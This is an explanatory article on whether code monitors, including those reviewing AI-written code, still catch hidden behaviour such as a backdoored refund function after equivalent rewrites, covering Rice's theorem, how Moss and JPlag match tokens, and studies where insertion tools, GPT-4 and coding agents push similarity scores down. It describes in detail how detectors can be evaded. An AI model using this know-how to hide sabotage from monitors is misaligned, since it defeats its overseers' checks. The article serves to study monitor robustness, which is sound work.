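# Can code monitors catch hidden behavior after the code is rewritten?

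## What a code monitor must decide, and why equivalent rewrites matter

A code monitor is a program, a model or a person that inspects code from an untrusted author and decides whether to flag it. The author may be a contractor, a stranger on the internet or, increasingly, an AI model. Models produce code faster than people can read it, and their developers cannot rule out that a model will write harmful code, by accident or on purpose. Some plans for using untrusted models therefore have a monitor read the models' code.

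OpenAI already runs a reviewer of this general kind. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads every change the company's engineers propose to its code. By October 2025, the model also handled more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Any such reviewer can miss a bad program or raise a false alarm about a good one. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat more misses to get fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. Someone guarding against deliberate sabotage might well choose a different balance.

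Sabotage is usually hidden behavior, which is something a program does outside its stated purpose, often only on rare inputs. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, describes a trapdoor as hidden code that responds to a special input and lets its user past the normal security checks. Its *Logic/Time Bomb* entry covers code that disrupts a product at a certain time or once some condition holds. A program containing either can look and act normal until the code is triggered.

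Programmers can write the same program in endlessly many ways, so a monitor that reacts to how code looks may flag one version and pass another that does exactly the same thing.

### Copied code and harmful code

Much of the research on disguised code comes from programming courses, where students copy a classmate's solution and alter it to hide the source. Teachers use plagiarism detectors, which score pairs of programs by similarity so that a person can inspect the most similar ones. They need this help because a class of only 50 students yields 1,225 pairs, as Sağlam and Schmid (2025) point out in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*. Moss's maintainers warn on the long-running detector's Stanford home page, *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, that the tool cannot determine why two programs are similar and that its scores prove nothing until a person looks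 at the code.

A plagiarism detector helps determine whether one program was derived from another, while a monitor must decide whether a program does something it should not. Both have to handle disguised code, but they should treat equal behavior differently. Thirty students who independently solve the same exercise may submit programs that do the same thing on every input, and a plagiarism detector should flag none of them. A monitor should give programs that do the same thing the same verdict, whoever wrote them and however they look. Two programs can also share nearly all their text while only one of them is harmful. Evidence about plagiarism detectors therefore applies only partly to monitors.

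For example, the Python function below determines whether a shop should approve a refund. The stated policy is to approve requests of up to 200 dollars made within 30 days of purchase.

```python
def approve_refund(account, amount, days):
    limit = 200
    window = 30
    if account == 7316:
        return True
    if amount > limit:
        return False
    if days > window:
        return False
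    return True
```

The fourth and fifth lines are the hidden behavior: account 7316 gets its money back whatever it asks for. Delete them and the function follows the policy exactly, though four fifths of the text is unchanged. Now compare a version that looks quite different:

```python
def approve_refund(a, b, c):
    in_policy = b <= 200 and c <= 30
    return in_policy or a == 7316
```

The exception survives. If the account is 7316, the last line returns "true" regardless of the other values. For any other account the result is just `in_policy`, which is true when the amount and the delay are both within bounds, as in the original. Three requests show the pattern:

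| Account | Amount | Days | Stated policy | Ten-line version | Three-line version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 150 | 10 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1001 | 5000 | 400 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 7316 | 5000 | 400 | refuse | approve | approve |

A monitor that flags the first version but passes the second is wrong about one of them, in this case plainly the second.

### What "equivalent" means

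A semantics-preserving rewrite changes a program's text without changing what the program does on any input. Pei, Li and colleagues (2023) define this formally in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, requiring the original and rewritten code to produce the same output for every input. Their simplest example is a pair of assignments, `x=2; y=4`, which a programmer can swap because neither affects the other.

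"Every input" is a strong condition, and anyone who calls a rewrite equivalent has to say which inputs the program can receive. The two refund functions are equivalent for whole numbers, but not for Python's special value "not a number", which fails every greater-than or less-than comparison. If the amount is "not a number", the account is ordinary and the purchase is recent, the ten-line version approves the refund because the test "greater than 200" fails, while the three-line version refuses it because the test "at most 200" also fails.

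A weaker notion of equivalence covers only the inputs that somebody has tried. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, Le, Afshari and Su call two programs equivalent modulo a set of inputs if they agree on that set, though they may differ on any others. They used this idea to test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Their tool ran a C program on chosen inputs and randomly deleted some of the statements that never executed. These deletions should not change the program's behavior on the same inputs, so any difference after compilation exposed a compiler bug. In eleven months they reported 147 confirmed bugs in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

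The same fact is a problem for a monitor, because an author would put hidden behavior in the statements that a test run never reaches, which Le and colleagues could delete without affecting the tests. Suppose the shop has 10,000 accounts and a tester tries 100 requests from accounts picked at random. The chance that any of them comes from account 7316 is about one percent. The other 99 percent of the time, the refund function and an honest version of it give the same results on every test.

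Equivalence can also miss relevant behavior, because most definitions compare outputs and ignore speed, memory and power use. In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D'Silva, Payer and Song describe a function that uses a secret key and then overwrites it with zero so that no copy stays in memory. Nothing reads the variable after that, so an optimizing compiler removes the overwrite as wasted work. Researchers have formally proved this type of optimization correct, and the function still computes the same result, but the key stays in memory, where an attacker might find it. In *Silent Bugs Matter*, Xu, Lu and colleagues likewise conclude that compilers which preserve a program's meaning can still introduce security bugs.

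Whether two programs are equivalent depends on which effects count, so those effects need to be listed first. Here, "what a program does" covers everything it returns, prints, stores or sends, but not how long it takes or what it leaves behind in memory. A monitor that must protect secret keys needs a stricter definition, under which fewer rewrites count as harmless.

### The kinds of rewriting

Rewrites differ a good deal in how much of the program they disturb. The table applies one of each kind to the refund function.

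| Kind of rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and names | `limit = 200` | `x1 = 200  # refund cap` |
| Data and types | `limit = 200` | `limit = 2 * 100` |
| Inserted or reordered statements | `limit = 200; window = 30` | `window = 30; spare = 0; limit = 200` |
| Restructured control flow and functions | the last five lines | `return not (amount > limit or days > window)` |
| Complete rewriting by a model | the whole body | `return a == 7316 or max(b - 200, c - 30) <= 0` |

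(Renaming `limit` means renaming it everywhere it occurs, of course.)

Changes to layout and names are the easiest to make and undo. Sağlam and Schmid note that renaming has no effect on detectors that compare tokens (units of code such as "loop start" or "assignment"), because those tools drop the names before comparing. Changes to data usually fail to evade them too. Inserting, reordering and restructuring code are more serious, since they alter the sequence of tokens being compared.

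Models that read code as text have no such protection from renaming. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that rewrote programs and checked whether a model's answer changed. Renaming appeared in 86.5 percent of the studies, inserted code that never runs in 64.5 percent, and altered control flow in 58 percent. Only 24.5 percent changed how the program is divided into functions, and fewer than a tenth swapped one library call for an equivalent one. So a claim that a model withstands rewriting may well rest on tests of renaming and dead code, which are among the milder changes an author can make.

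The catalogue also contains changes that are not equivalent under a strict definition. Some studies insert or delete print statements, on the grounds that the printed text does not matter to the program's logic. Others replace reading from a file with reading from the console. If the monitor is meant to check what a program prints or which files it opens, a changed verdict after such an edit may be correct.

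Equivalence is harder to establish when a language model rewrites the whole program. If a tool applies a fixed rule, such as turning one type of loop into another, someone can prove once that the rule preserves behavior and rely on that proof every time. A model that rewrites a program from scratch follows no fixed rule. It may drop the exception for account 7316 or add a fault of its own, so each new program has to be checked separately for equivalence to the old one.

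### Robustness: the same verdict after a rewrite

Write D(p) for the verdict that monitor D gives on program p, and T(p) for the program after rewrite T. The monitor is robust to a class of rewrites if

D(T(p)) = D(p)

for every program p and every rewrite T in the class. Pei and colleagues state the same condition for code models in general. It is convenient to test, because nobody needs to know the correct verdict: one takes a program, rewrites it and compares the two answers.

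Fairly simple rewrites can break the condition. Pei and colleagues asked models to predict a function's name from its code, then reordered statements that did not depend on each other. The prediction changed in 18 percent of cases for Meta's CodeLlama, 43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 61 percent for code2vec, an older neural network. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and guessing a name is a different task from spotting sabotage, so the percentages are weak evidence about a monitor built today. Their more lasting result is a model that never broke the condition, because its structure guarantees the same output after any reordering that respects the dependencies between statements. Training on many rewritten examples does not guarantee this.

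The problem also occurs outside neural networks. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (Kincaid and Zhu, 2026) discusses a loop that counts from 1 to 5. Polyhedral analysis, a standard mathematical technique, proves that the counter stays between 1 and 5. If the loop also has a second variable that keeps a running total and never affects the counter, the same technique proves only that the counter is at most 5. Both results are true, but the second is weaker. The technique extrapolates from a few passes through the loop, and the extrapolation depends on how it happens to represent the facts gathered so far.

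Robustness alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that passes every program is robust to every rewrite, and so is one that flags every program. A monitor that misses the refund exception in both the ten-line and three-line versions also satisfies the equation. A monitor's builder therefore has to measure misses and false alarms as well as robustness, and specify which class of rewrites the monitor should be robust to, since no useful monitor can be robust to all of them.

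### What Rice's theorem rules out

That last claim follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem concerns questions about what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. If the answer to such a question is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, then no program can answer it correctly in all cases.

The proof shows that a perfect checker could be used to solve a problem that no program can solve. Suppose a checker could read any program and always correctly answer whether it ever approves a refund outside the policy. For any program A and any input, we can build a program B that runs A on that input, discards the result, and then runs the ten-line refund function. If A eventually finishes, B behaves like the refund function, including its exception, so the checker must answer "yes". If A runs forever, B never reaches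 the refund code and never approves anything, so the checker must answer "no". The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether A finishes, without the checker having to run B. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker cannot exist. The same construction works for other behaviors, with a different program in place of the refund function.

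This rules out a monitor that always answers and is always right about behavior. It also limits robustness, even for monitors that make mistakes. Suppose a monitor always answers and gives equivalent programs the same verdict, right or wrong. Whether it flags a program then depends only on what the program does, so being flagged is a property of behavior, and running the monitor correctly determines whether any program has that property. By Rice's theorem, this is possible only if all programs have the property or none do, so the monitor must flag everything or nothing. Allowing it to answer "unknown" doesn't help, because it would still have to give every program the same answer. The argument applies to language models as much as to any other software.

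Kincaid and Zhu therefore define robustness relative to a stated class of relationships between programs. For narrower classes, they describe analyses that are guaranteed to behave predictably when a programmer renames variables or unrolls a loop (writes out some of its repetitions one after another).

Useful monitors are still possible under the theorem. A monitor can be designed to err in one direction. For example, it could flag every function that compares an account number with a fixed value before approving a payment. This would catch both refund functions above, but it would also raise false alarms on shops with a legitimate test account. A monitor can also answer "unknown" on hard cases and pass them to a person, or accept only code in a restricted form. The ten-line refund function has no loops and only four paths from its first line to a "return", so a checker can compare each path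 with the stated policy. Three paths match the policy for every whole-number input. The fourth, for account 7316, approves requests that the policy forbids, and the checker can report this with certainty.

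## How plagiarism detectors match programs, and where matching breaks

Plagiarism detectors look for stretches of code that two programs share, without working out what either program does. How they search determines which rewritten copies they can still match. The two most widely used tools are Moss, which the computer scientist Alex Aiken has run as a free online service since 1997, and JPlag, which researchers in Karlsruhe, Germany, have developed since 1996. Both tools reduce each program to a simplified list of tokens, then look for runs of tokens that the two lists share.

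### Turning code into tokens

JPlag parses a program to work out its grammatical structure, then records tokens for the main structural elements. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short Java method that prints the square root plus one for each whole number from 0 to `n - 1`.

| Code | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `printRoots(int n) {` | method start, variable |
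| `for (int i=0; i<n; i++) {` | loop start, variable, assign |
| `double d = sqrt(i);` | variable, apply |
| `d++;` | assign |
| `println(d);` | apply |
| `}` | loop end |
| `}` | method end |

"Apply" stands for a method call. JPlag compares only these eleven tokens, which leave out names, types, numbers, comments, layout and arithmetic. The tokens carry a little more meaning than the raw symbols. For example, an opening brace becomes "method start" or "loop start" depending on its role. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen, in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (2002), chose such tokens because two unrelated programs are less likely to share them by chance.

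Reformatting the loop or changing `double` to `float`, like renaming, leaves all eleven tokens unchanged. The plagiarists whom Prechelt and colleagues studied changed the layout 48 times and the names 44 times, and gained nothing by it. The similarity score depends only on the tokens, so rewrites that preserve them cannot change it, and nobody has to test for this.

The same simplification hides some changes in behavior. Rules like JPlag's produce the same tokens if the limit in the refund function rises from 200 dollars to 20,000, or if a "greater than" becomes a "less than". That suits a teacher, since a copy with one number changed is still a copy. But a monitor built on these tokens could not detect the account number 7316, because the tokens leave it out.

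Moss simplifies code in much the same way, removing layout and comments and replacing every name with one fixed symbol. Early versions matched two stretches of code only if a consistent renaming turned one into the other. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken found in *Winnowing* (2003) that using a single symbol for all names worked just as well if matches had to be one symbol longer.

### Moss: comparing a sample of each program

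Moss has to search large collections quickly, so it compares a small sample of each program. It converts every run of k consecutive tokens, including overlapping ones, to a hash, a number that is always the same for identical runs and almost always different for different runs. It keeps some of these hashes as the program's fingerprints. Two programs that share a fingerprint almost certainly share a run of k tokens.

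Winnowing is the rule Moss uses to choose which hashes to keep. It has two settings, a noise threshold k and a guarantee threshold t. Moss ignores matches shorter than k and always finds matches of length t or longer. It slides a window of t − k + 1 hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If hashes tie for smallest, it keeps the rightmost one.

*Mossad* (Devore-McDonald and Berger, 2020) gives a small example with k = 3 and t = 5. The program is two lines of C, `int hello = 0;` and `return hello;`, which give eight tokens and therefore six overlapping runs of three. The example's hash values are made up.

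| Run of three tokens | Hash |
|---|---|
| type, name, equals | 30 |
| name, equals, number | 15 |
| equals, number, semicolon | 56 |
| number, semicolon, return | 83 |
| semicolon, return, name | 71 |
| return, name, semicolon | 10 |

The window covers 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 hashes, so it has four positions: (30, 15, 56), (15, 56, 83), (56, 83, 71) and (83, 71, 10). The smallest values are 15, 15, 56 and 10. Both 15s are the same hash, which falls in two overlapping windows, so Moss stores it once. The fingerprints are 15, 56 and 10.

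Now suppose a second program contains five of the same tokens in a row: name, equals, number, semicolon, return. Those five tokens contain three runs of three, with hashes 15, 56 and 83, which fill one window. That window occurs in both programs, and Moss chooses which hash to keep based only on the window's contents, so it keeps 15 in both and finds the match. This works for any k and t because a run of t tokens contains t − k + 1 runs of k tokens, enough to fill one window, and identical windows yield identical fingerprints wherever they occur in the two programs.

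For shorter runs, the result depends on the neighboring code. If the programs share only "equals, number, semicolon, return", they have the hashes 56 and 83 in common. The first program keeps 56. The second might have a 40 just before the 56 and a 12 just after the 83. Every window containing 56 then also contains a smaller hash, so Moss never keeps 56 and misses the match. Moss can find a shared run of fewer than k tokens only as part of a longer one.

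Simpler ways of sampling hashes are less reliable. Keeping every tenth hash fails if someone inserts a token at the top of the file, because all later hashes shift by one place. Keeping every hash divisible by some fixed number avoids that problem but doesn't guarantee any hashes from a given passage. When Schleimer and colleagues applied that rule to 500,000 web pages, with 50 as the divisor, it kept no hash in one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters. Even on random data, a divisibility rule that stores as many fingerprints as winnowing would store none for about 13.5 percent of passages of the length at which winnowing guarantees one.

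Winnowing also reduces the number of hashes Moss has to store. When a window of w hashes moves one place to the right, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 hashes. If the smallest of these lies anywhere but at the two ends, it is the smallest in both windows and Moss stores nothing new. Moss stores a new fingerprint only if the smallest is at one of the two ends, which on random data happens with probability 2/(w + 1). For w = 3 that is one half, and the example kept three hashes out of six. With windows of 100 hashes, Schleimer and colleagues expected to keep 1.98 percent of the hashes from their web pages and kept 1.99 percent.

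They also wrote that after years of service they had seen no false alarms from Moss, and that every miss had come from a programming bug or a user's misunderstanding. They defined both terms narrowly. A false alarm meant two different runs with the same hash, and a miss meant a shared run that Moss should have found but did not. A disguised copy that no longer shares a run of t tokens with its source is not a miss under this definition, though a teacher would call it one.

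### JPlag: covering one program with pieces of another

JPlag does not sample. It uses greedy string tiling, a method by Michael Wise that tries to cover as much as possible of one token list with pieces of the other:

1. Find the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs, ignoring tokens that already belong to a match.
2. Mark the tokens of that run as used in both programs. If several runs tie for longest, mark all those that do not overlap.
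3. Repeat until no remaining shared run reaches the minimum match length, M.

If the matches cover C tokens in each program, and the programs have |A| and |B| tokens, the similarity score is

2C / (|A| + |B|),

expressed as a percentage. JPlag can match a run wherever it occurs, so moving a whole method to another part of the file makes little difference. It uses each token only once, so pasting a copied passage in twice does not raise the score.

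Adding new code lowers the similarity score. If a student copies a program of 100 tokens and appends 100 unrelated ones, 200 of the 300 tokens in the two programs match, so the score is 67 percent. Dividing the number of copied tokens by the length of the shorter program would give 100 percent, but Prechelt and colleagues preferred to reserve that score for programs that match completely.

Maisch and colleagues use their square-root method to show how a rewrite disrupts matching. They replace the `for` loop with a `while` loop, so `i` is created before the loop and incremented at the end of the loop body. They also move `d++` into the print statement. The output stays the same.

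| Rewritten code | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `printRoots(int n) {` | method start, variable |
| `int i = 0;` | variable |
| `while (i < n) {` | loop start |
| `double d = sqrt(i);` | variable, apply |
| `println(++d);` | apply, assign |
| `i++;` | assign |
| `}` | loop end |
| `}` | method end |

This list also has eleven tokens. Maisch and colleagues line up the two lists from top to bottom and find four matching stretches: "method start, variable", "loop start, variable", "apply, assign" and "loop end, method end". Each is only two tokens long, so with a minimum match length of 3, the detector would discard all four and the similarity would be 0 percent.

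Greedy string tiling does slightly better than this because it can match runs at different positions in the two lists. The run "variable, loop start, variable" occupies the second to fourth places in the original and the third to fifth in the rewrite. With a minimum match length of 3, this three-token run counts, and the score is 6/22, or 27 percent. A minimum of 4 or more brings the score to zero. JPlag's actual minimum for Java is 9, so the example's conclusion still holds.

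The example also shows that a greedy search can cover fewer tokens than the best possible match. With a minimum match length of 2, the four lined-up stretches would cover eight tokens. JPlag takes the three-token run first, which leaves "method start" unmatched, so it covers only seven. Prechelt and colleagues accepted such losses because finding the best possible covering would take too long.

### What the minimum match length trades away

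Without a minimum match length, almost any two programs would look alike. *Mitigating Automated Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detection Systems* (Sağlam, 2025) includes another short method, which does a different job from the square-root method: it prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. Its eight tokens are method start, variable, loop start, variable, apply, assign, loop end and method end. The table shows the scores from greedy string tiling when the original square-root method is compared with its disguised copy and with the squares method.

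| Minimum match length | Disguised copy | Different program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the minimum match length removes the disguised copy's matches before it removes the chance resemblance. The copy ranks higher than the chance resemblance only when the minimum is 1. At that setting, token order doesn't matter, and the copy scores 100 percent because it contains the same tokens as the original in the same numbers.

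No setting can reliably distinguish copies from independent work when programs are this short. Sağlam points out that if an assignment has only a few sensible solutions, students who work independently will hand in nearly identical programs, and neither a tool nor a person can tell these from copies. On longer programs, a suitable minimum match length works much better, because a long run of tokens is unlikely to recur by accident.

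In *JPlag*, an earlier and fuller account of their study, Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2000) tried twelve minimum match lengths between 3 and 40 on student programs and on copies that volunteers had disguised. They scored each setting by adding the percentage of flagged pairs that were real copies to three times the percentage of real copies flagged. They tripled the second figure because they considered a missed copy much worse than a false alarm, which only takes some of a teacher's time. On the sets with many disguised copies, long minimums did consistently badly because they missed too many copies, and very short ones often did badly because they raised false alarms. Values from 7 to 11 were the most reliable, and JPlag's default became 9. Sağlam gives the current defaults as 9 for Java and 12 for C++ and Python.

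Schleimer and colleagues saw that at one value of k the reported matches were mostly real copying, while at an only slightly smaller value obvious chance matches appeared in large numbers. Prechelt and colleagues found that a moderately wrong minimum match length did little harm. The first observation comes from informal inspection of Moss's output and the second from a systematic test, but both may well be right, because Schleimer and colleagues were judging individual matches and Prechelt and colleagues were judging whole pairs of programs. A few chance matches will rarely lift a pair above a cutoff such as 50 percent.

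That cutoff is a second threshold, with its own trade-off. One of the Karlsruhe assignments had solutions averaging 43 lines, and its 1,770 pairs included six that the researchers classed as plagiarism. With a cutoff of 39 percent, JPlag flagged all six along with 28 innocent pairs. Raising the cutoff to 68 percent eliminated the false alarms but missed five of the six. Prechelt and colleagues suspected that these students had only partly worked together, so the six are a hard test. Lowering the minimum match length generally raises scores, so a cutoff chosen for one minimum may be wrong for another.

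### How a small edit removes a long match

A detector with a minimum match length counts shared tokens only in unbroken runs of at least that length. Suppose two programs share a run of 16 tokens and the minimum is 9. One extra token in the middle splits the run into two runs of 8, and JPlag discards both. If the extra token came after the fourteenth instead, a run of 14 would remain and still count. In the worst case, two programs could have eight of every nine tokens match, in the same order, and still score 0 percent.

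Prechelt and colleagues call this "local confusion". Inserting a token can cause it, as can splitting a short stretch and swapping the halves. Moss has a similar weakness. It misses every piece shorter than k and may miss pieces between k and t. A short run may be left over from a broken copy, or two students may have happened to write it, and a minimum length cannot separate the two cases. A monitor that searched new programs for runs of tokens from known harmful code would have the same problem.

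An edit breaks only the matches near it, however. Sağlam notes that if someone rewrites the first quarter of a program and leaves the rest alone, the score cannot fall below about 75 percent, because the other three quarters still match. To escape notice, a plagiarist has to break up matching runs throughout the program, with changes that suit each place and preserve the program's behavior. Prechelt and colleagues thought few students would be inventive and patient enough to do this, and for years teachers could assume that hiding a copy took more work than solving the exercise.

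Maisch and colleagues argue that automated rewriting has undermined this assumption, since a program or a language model can make such changes throughout a file. JPlag's developers have responded by adding steps before and after the matching that try to undo the effects of these changes. *Obfuscation-Resilient Software Plagiarism Detection with JPlag* (Sağlam, Hahner and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps for version 5.0.

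## How much rewriting it takes to fool a plagiarism detector

Teachers have long assumed that hiding a copy is as hard as doing the assignment. Mike Joy, a developer of the plagiarism detector Sherlock, shared this view. He told Devore-McDonald and Berger that students who can get a copy past Sherlock, JPlag or Moss can already program well. If so, a detector doesn't have to catch every disguised copy, because the people able to fool it have little reason to copy.

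The assumption still holds fairly well for students who have a few hours to rewrite a program, even with a chatbot's help, but it fails for software that rewrites programs automatically, which takes almost no skill or patience to run.

### Students with a few hours

In *Criminal Minds*, Maisch, Schmid and colleagues (2026) asked first-year computer science students to disguise a program as a plagiarist would. The volunteers, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany and KTH in Stockholm, each received a working Java program of 340 to 380 lines that plays the game Dots and Boxes. They had to make it unrecognizable without breaking it. One group could use any method, while the other was told to include language models. Everyone could run functional tests as often as they liked.

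The students produced 35 altered programs, which the researchers compared with the originals using JPlag. As a baseline, they also compared ten solutions that teaching assistants had written independently, and the most similar pair scored 26 percent. The median similarity between a copy and its source was 79 percent in Karlsruhe and 70 percent in Stockholm. Only three copies scored below 26 percent, and only one student got a low score with a program that still worked properly. A teacher who checked the most similar pairs first would have seen nearly all the copies before any independent work.

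The kinds of changes the students made help explain this. Maisch and colleagues counted 213 changes in 26 student logs. The most common kind was renaming, with 62, and many others affected only comments and documentation. JPlag ignores all of these. One student changed the program's text strings, believing that a detector would compare them. Most students also tried deeper changes, and 16 of the 26 changed the program's decision logic at least once. But a good disguise requires such changes throughout the program, and few students had time to make them.

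Language models did not reliably help the students disguise their copies. Fifteen logs mention a model, usually ChatGPT, including half of those from students with a free choice of method. Some of the least similar copies came from these students. However, the models often returned code that failed the tests or broke the course's rules, and Maisch and colleagues suspect that a vague request such as "change everything" still produces only small changes. A clean comparison with manual work isn't possible, because the other 11 students may have used a model without recording it. The best disguise came from a student who deliberately restructured the whole program and documented each step, the kind of skilled student Joy had in mind.

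The participants spent between 15 minutes and three hours, and every copy that scored below 50 percent took at least an hour. Nobody timed how long they would have needed to write the game themselves, so the study supports the old assumption only indirectly. The volunteers were also stronger than their classmates, so ordinary students would probably do worse. Those in Karlsruhe averaged 57 of 80 points on their coursework, compared with 48 for the whole course. Better models could quickly change these results. In a poster also called *Criminal Minds*, Maisch, Schmid and Glassey (2026) announced plans to repeat the exercise in fall 2026.

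A model can also write a solution from the assignment text, so a detector has no classmate's program to match it with. Maisch and colleagues describe two early tests. In 2022, Stella Biderman and Edward Raff showed that GPT-J, an early open model, could write solutions to introductory Java assignments that passed the tests and that Moss did not flag. A year later, Zachary Taylor and colleagues had GPT-3 write 150 programs for one assignment, and in half the cases they told it to evade plagiarism detection. The instruction did not help the programs evade detection, and it made them work less well.

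### Adding statements that do nothing

Devore-McDonald and Berger disproved the assumption in 2020 with Mossad, a tool that can fool a plagiarism detector even if its user understands neither the program nor the detector. Mossad inserts statements that don't change what the program does, such as declarations of unused variables. After each insertion, it compiles the program and keeps the change only if the compiled code is identical to the original's. It also reruns the detector, and stops once the similarity score falls below a chosen target.

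The researchers tested Mossad on three C assignments from university courses: sorting a list of strings, converting part of an image to grayscale, and computing a standard counting formula by recursion. Each assignment had 120 to 135 student solutions, none longer than 116 lines. The researchers picked five solutions at random from each assignment, disguised them with a target of 25 percent, and ran the detector on the whole class. They repeated the test with three other detectors.

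| Detector | Mean score, pairs with a Mossad copy | Mean score, pairs of student programs |
|---|---|---|
| Moss | 15.4% | 26.2% (most similar pairs only) |
| JPlag | 1.1% | 28.2% |
| Sherlock | 6.2% | 24.1% |
| Fett | 5.9% | 45% |

The 26.2 percent figure for Moss needs care because Moss reports only the 250 most similar pairs in a large class, about 3 percent of all pairs among 135 students. Typical pairs of independent solutions score lower than those, so the result shows that Mossad's copies sit well down the list a teacher would work through, not that they look like average independent work. The JPlag average covers all pairs but probably includes some real copying. Devore-McDonald and Berger looked at five pairs that scored 100 percent and thought about half could reasonably raise suspicion. However, a few real copies would not explain a gap between 1 and 28 percent.

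Unlike the other detectors, Fett lines up the grammatical structure of two programs and subtracts points for gaps, so it has no minimum match length to exploit. The inserted statements still fooled it by creating gaps. Fett would be harder to fool in Java, where it discards the kind of expression that Mossad inserts, but Devore-McDonald and Berger expect that other useless statements would work there.

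Keeping a detector's scores secret would give only limited protection. Devore-McDonald and Berger also built two simpler versions of Mossad that never check the score, and the copies these produced averaged 16.7 and 19.6 percent on Moss, not much worse than the full tool's. Both versions relied on a rough estimate of how finely Moss compares programs, which the researchers had obtained by probing Moss beforehand. A few copies from the simpler versions scored above 30 percent, whereas someone using the full tool, which checks the score as it runs, knows before handing in the program that its score is under the target.

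Mossad makes its insertions at random, so it can also produce many disguised versions of the same program. The researchers made 30 versions of each of five solutions and compared the versions with one another. The 250 most similar pairs in each set averaged 12.1 percent similarity, and the highest score was 27 percent. A whole class could therefore submit versions of one solution without their similarity to one another exposing the copying.

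### Refactoring tools and GPT-4

Sağlam and Schmid compared insertion with two other kinds of rewriting on six assignments. The first used an automatic refactoring tool, which restructures code by fixed rules that preserve its behavior, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" and reversing the condition. For the second, they gave GPT-4 five student programs per assignment and 15 differently worded requests to restructure them. The table gives median similarity scores from JPlag without the defenses its developers have since added.

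| Assignment | Mean lines | Unrelated programs | After insertion | After refactoring | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search, Java | 131 | 5% | 11% | 19% | 55% |
| Minimum spanning tree, Java | 85 | 0% | 20% | 18% | 67% |
| Tic-tac-toe, Java | 236 | 6% | 5% | 14% | 28% |
| Board game, Java | 1,529 | 16% | 19% | 35% | not tested |
| Homework 1, C++ | 282 | 10% | 19% | not tested | 20% |
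| Homework 5, C++ | 123 | 12% | 19% | not tested | 41% |

To spot copying, a teacher relies on the separation, which is how much more similar copies are to their source than unrelated programs are to each other. After insertion, the separation was under 10 percentage points on five of the six assignments. On tic-tac-toe it was slightly negative, meaning that a typical disguised copy was less similar to its source than two unrelated programs were to each other. Refactoring left a separation of 8 to 19 points. Refactoring had less effect on the board game, perhaps because complex changes are hard to apply throughout a long program. Insertion worked about as well on the board game as on the other assignments, so a program's length alone gives no protection.

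The two C++ figures for insertion reflect the insertion tool more than they reflect JPlag. Sağlam and Schmid used Mossad for those assignments, and half of its copies scored within about one point of each other, just under 20 percent, presumably because Mossad stopped once it reached its target. For the Java programs, they used a different tool, which inserts statements wherever it can.

GPT-4 was much less predictable than the insertion tool. On tic-tac-toe, the middle half of GPT-4's copies scored between 11 and 61 percent, compared with 3 to 10 percent for the tool's copies. The assignment affected the result more than the wording of the request did. GPT-4 also sometimes returned incomplete or invalid code, and for three programs of more than 300 lines it produced nothing usable in over 50 attempts. A low score didn't always mean that GPT-4 had disguised the program well, because nothing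 guaranteed that its versions behaved like the originals. Sağlam and Schmid suggest that changed behavior may explain some of the low scores on the C++ assignments. In *Same Same But Different*, Maisch and colleagues also judged rewriting by AI "not particularly strong", because the copies' scores overlapped only a little with those of unrelated programs.

In *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools*, Cheers, Lin and Smith (2021) tested 11 plagiarism detectors on altered versions of 575 student programs. They used 14 kinds of change, from added comments to reordered statements, and applied each in 10 to 100 percent of the possible places. In separate tests, they pasted in code from other programs. They left out Moss because it often hung on large collections.

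No existing tool withstood small structural changes spread throughout a program, though JPlag and Plaggie, a similar tool, were the most robust overall. Cheers and colleagues also built a simple detector that compares dependence graphs (maps of which statements affect which others). It was potentially more robust to pervasive changes, even though the test was arguably unfair to it. The software that altered the programs shuffled statements without checking whether they depended on each other, so some versions behaved differently from the original or would not compile, and their dependence graphs ought to differ too.

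They also measured only how far each tool's scores fell, not whether copies still scored higher than independent work. A tool that gave every pair 100 percent would count as perfectly robust by that measure, even though it couldn't tell copies from independent work.

### Coding agents and whole projects

A coding agent can now rewrite a program more easily than a student pasting code into a chat window with an older model such as GPT-4, because it can edit a whole project, run the tests and fix what it broke. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) gave agents six open-source Python projects of roughly 900 to 10,000 lines. A human operator pasted in fixed instructions, none of which asked the agent to hide a copy, and otherwise typed only "Continue".

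In the first trial, five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, each rewrote the same project under three different instructions. When the models had to keep the file layout, the median similarity to the original was 64 percent. It fell to 51 percent when they were asked for a different programming style, and to 22 percent when they were asked to redesign the project from scratch. Fourteen of the 15 rewrites failed their tests at first, but the models fixed all of them.

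Moumoula and colleagues then repeated the ground-up request on all six projects, using three of the models three times each. The median score over these 54 rewrites was 12.6 percent. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5 percent against one another, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own source, so JPlag's scores did not distinguish those 22 from unrelated code. None of the models was among the strongest available at the time, so current agents may well evade detection better.

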